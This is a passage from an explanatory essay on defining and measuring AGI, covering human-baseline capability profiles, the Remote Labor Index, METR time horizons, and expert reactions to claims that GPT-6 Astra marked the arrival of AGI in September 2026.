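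Their protocol, published in March 2026, has three steps. First, the system attempts a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be new to the system, vary in format and difficulty, and be independently audited. Next, a large sample of adults attempts the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the testers calculate what percentage of the people the system outperformed on each faculty. This produces a profile of ten percentages, each with an estimate of its uncertainty.

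Suppose a system outperforms 99% of people on nine of ten faculties but only 30% on learning. Burnell and colleagues would focus on the 30% rather than the average of about 92%, because a system below the human median on even one faculty will probably struggle with some real work. They expect a system above the median on all ten to do well in many real situations. Even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten would need further scrutiny, since no sample of people covers everything that people can do.

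This fits the definition of AGI better than a single score does, because it compares the machine with actual people and shows where the machine is weak. But so far it is mostly a plan. The profiles in the paper are of imaginary systems, and Burnell and colleagues acknowledge large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, which they were working with academics to fill.

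Tools also make testing difficult. If a system can search the Internet during a history test, the test measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. Removing the tools avoids this problem but makes the test less realistic, because the system will have them in actual use. Burnell and colleagues want to evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools, but think testers will have to decide the details for each test.

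They also admit that nobody has established how well scores on the ten faculties predict job performance, so they recommend testing systems directly on real work as well. They think cognitive tests are better for explaining why a system fails, and tests on real work are better for predicting its economic effects.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in trades such as animation, architecture and game development. Evaluators compare the agent's finished work with the professional's. The score is the percentage of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good.

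In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for GPT-6 Astra and the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

A machine as good as the professionals would score close to 50%, not 100%. If a second freelancer, exactly as skilled as the first, redid every project, evaluators would prefer the second one's work about as often as the first one's, and the second would score a little over 50% because ties count in the newcomer's favor. The comparison is rough, since the original work had already earned its fee and may have been better than average. Still, 41.3% is much closer to parity than it looks, while 21% is far from it.

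A system could also reach 41% by being excellent in two fifths of the trades and useless in the rest. As with the payroll program, it would then matter whether clients could tell in advance where it would fail.

The choice of reference group matters a lot here. A typical adult, given briefs for an animated film and a set of architectural drawings, would probably fail both. Hardly any single freelancer could match the specialists on 41% of projects in so many trades. Claude Fable 5.2 therefore does far better on this index than an ordinary person would, though it falls short of the professionals.

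### How long a task a model can finish

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, records how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, then has a model try the same tasks. Models usually do worse on tasks that take people longer. METR finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time and calls this the model's time horizon.

The best model's time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on a new, harder set of tasks with answers it can check. It also estimates that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate that would increase them tenfold in a year.

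The 27 hours are the time a person would need, and the model may take much less. A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length, so you can't give it three days' work and trust the result. Horizons for more reliable work are shorter. When the best model could do one-hour tasks half the time, the tasks it could do 80% of the time took people only about 15 minutes.

Most of METR's tasks involve software, so time horizons are little evidence of breadth. A model's time horizon on programming tasks could grow from one day to one year without the model getting any better at comforting a frightened patient. But on coding and optimization, METR finds that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested. The best systems of late 2026 meet a demanding version of the human standard in that part of cognitive work.

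### An uneven profile

Researchers often call the abilities of current systems "jagged" because they are strong in some areas and weak in others. GPT-5, for example, got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories. People's abilities vary too, but someone who can solve research problems in mathematics can nearly always remember a conversation from the day before.

The AGI Society lists OpenAI's benchmark results for GPT-6 Astra, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a system can operate ordinary computer programs; and 41.4% on AutomationBench. At first sight, the system looks nearly perfect at mathematics and poor at other things.

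However, the percentages aren't comparable with one another. Most adults would score zero on that tier of FrontierMath, so even 5% there would be superhuman by ordinary standards. The 41.4% could be below or well above what people achieve, and you can't tell which without giving people the same tasks. This is why Burnell and colleagues want human results for every test.

Long-term memory remains the most disputed gap. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer suggests that AGI might require a model that learns continuously, and that agents have become so useful because they can write things down. Brockman replies that whether memories end up in the model's weights or in a scratchpad is one of the "details". He cares whether the system can learn from you and adapt to what you need. He says notes have gone "unreasonably far".

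Under a definition based on performance, notes such as the forgetful system's diary can count as memory if they work as well as a person's memory. Brockman's own interview gives a reason to doubt that they do. OpenAI had written instructions to show its models how the company does things, and Brockman says some of these instructions now make Astra perform worse because it can find better methods on its own. An experienced employee would normally stop following a training manual they had outgrown, but Astra evidently followed instructions it would have done better to ignore.

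### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. In Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman says that Astra might turn out to mark the arrival of AGI, but leaves users to decide. According to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman answered that the term no longer had the contractual effect it had in an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

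Jensen Huang was less cautious, writing on X on September 6 that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that NVIDIA had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and that Astra was trained on more than 100,000 of its chips. Huang promised in his post that another 400,000 would follow. His financial interest is a reason to want more evidence than his word, though it doesn't make him wrong.

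It is also unclear what Huang thought had changed. He had already said in March that AGI had been achieved, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, so if he was right then, AGI didn't arrive with Astra.

The AGI Society responded by assessing Astra against tests that researchers had proposed. Some of these have never been tried on Astra, and others hardly could be. Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test, for example, requires a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar house, and Astra has no body. For Turing's imitation game, the society relied on results from earlier GPT models.

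It also warns against crediting Astra with what other systems have done. Within days of the claims, OpenAI proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had generated the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to put it into a form that a computer could check, so the society could not count the work of both systems as evidence about Astra alone.

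In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), the computer scientist Toby Walsh says he would be amazed if Astra had matched every human cognitive ability. He is confident that someone can find something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, says no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra by, so she doesn't believe that it is AGI. That is a good reason to reject Huang's announcement, but if she is right, nobody can show that Astra isn't AGI either.

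Gary Marcus accused Huang of offering "no evidence and no definitions", according to *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, by the consulting firm Forrester. Forrester in turn accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus is one of Hendrycks's coauthors, but he replied to Huang with a list of ten tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to writing a Pulitzer-caliber book, writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay and making a Nobel-caliber discovery.

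The charge is partly unfair, because the bet dates from 2024, before both Astra and the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. But Forrester is right that the list is too demanding. Marcus and Brundage count eight successes out of ten as strong evidence of generality. Three of the tasks are at the level of major prizes, so a system must succeed at one or more of them to reach eight, which almost no human could do. Passing would be excellent evidence of AGI, but a system could easily have general intelligence and still fail.

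### Which definition each side needs

Brockman told Stratechery that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would "cross most people's AGI threshold". That standard depends on public opinion. He may well be right, since if they had seen a system like Astra ten years ago, many people would have called it AGI. His claim is harder to defend under the definition in his company's charter.

Walsh's argument depends on a strict definition like Legg's, under which a single persistent gap, such as one thing that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, would be enough to disqualify a system. The same gap would barely count against Astra under a definition that requires a system to do only most tasks.

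ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that could acquire any skill that a person can, as efficiently as a person can. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra meets this standard.

| Definition | Most relevant evidence | Does GPT-6 Astra meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter: outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | About 21% on the Remote Labor Index | No |
| "Competent AGI": reaches the median of skilled adults on most non-physical tasks | Outstanding at mathematics, far from parity on freelance projects | Probably not |
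| ARC Prize: learns any human skill as efficiently as people do | Beats the human baseline for efficiency in one kind of game | Not established |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: full marks for all ten abilities | Doubts about long-term memory | Almost certainly not |
| Legg's minimal AGI: no gap that a determined team can find | Walsh's bet that a child could expose one | Almost certainly not |
| Brockman: crosses most people's threshold | Public opinion | Possibly |

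The second row is the most likely to change soon. Claude Fable 5.2 came out two months after Astra and scored about twice as high on freelance projects. Someone who accepts "most tasks" as the standard could make a reasonable case that it meets the definition. Quattrociocchi and colleagues would still object that such arguments confuse high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. Their objection is stronger for puzzles and exams than for finished work that evaluators compare with a professional's.

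### Should people stop aiming at AGI?

Some people think the term has become useless. Information Age reports that Sam Altman, whose company's stated mission is to build AGI safely, has called it an "irrelevant marketing term". Even Huang has said that AGI doesn't really matter (TechRadar, *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn't really matter*). When he announced its arrival anyway, investors took little notice, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026).

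The alternative is to aim for specific capabilities and track each one. The release of Astra shows why this might work better. OpenAI's safety rules include a "critical" level for cybersecurity, at which a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. Axios reports that Astra was the first model to reach it. Calling Astra the start of the AGI era changed only the headlines, but reaching the critical level led OpenAI to delay the release for more safety tests and limit the most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

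Specific goals also suit systems with uneven abilities. A hospital choosing a system to read X-rays needs to know how often it misses a tumor, not whether it can write a screenplay. The proposal to replace AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence reflects a similar dissatisfaction with human breadth as a goal, although its own goal is also very broad.

The best reply is that a list of capabilities leaves out breadth, which has effects of its own. When machines took over one kind of work in the past, people could move to work that machines couldn't do. A bookkeeper whose calculations went to a computer could spend more time advising clients. If a machine could do every cognitive task as well and as cheaply as people, they would have no other cognitive work to move to. You couldn't tell that this point was close from any single item on a list of capabilities, because it depends on whether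 any cognitive task is missing from the list.

This reply supports only a strict definition. If a system can do most tasks but not all of them, people can still move to the remaining tasks, at least for a while. The looser definitions that come closest to justifying the claims of September 2026 are therefore the least useful for predicting whether a worker will still have something to do.

Chollet's warning that training can produce skill at a task without general ability also applies to a list of tasks, because developers can train for whatever is on it. Keeping breadth as the goal gives testers a reason to keep inventing tasks that nobody has prepared for. Burnell and colleagues' profile would let testers do this without having to declare whether a system has reached AGI.

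Companies wouldn't abandon the goal just because people stopped using the term "AGI". Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI wants to build "one AGI, one system" for people to use at home and at work. As long as companies are spending enormous sums trying to build a single system that can do everything, outsiders need a way to check how much it can do.
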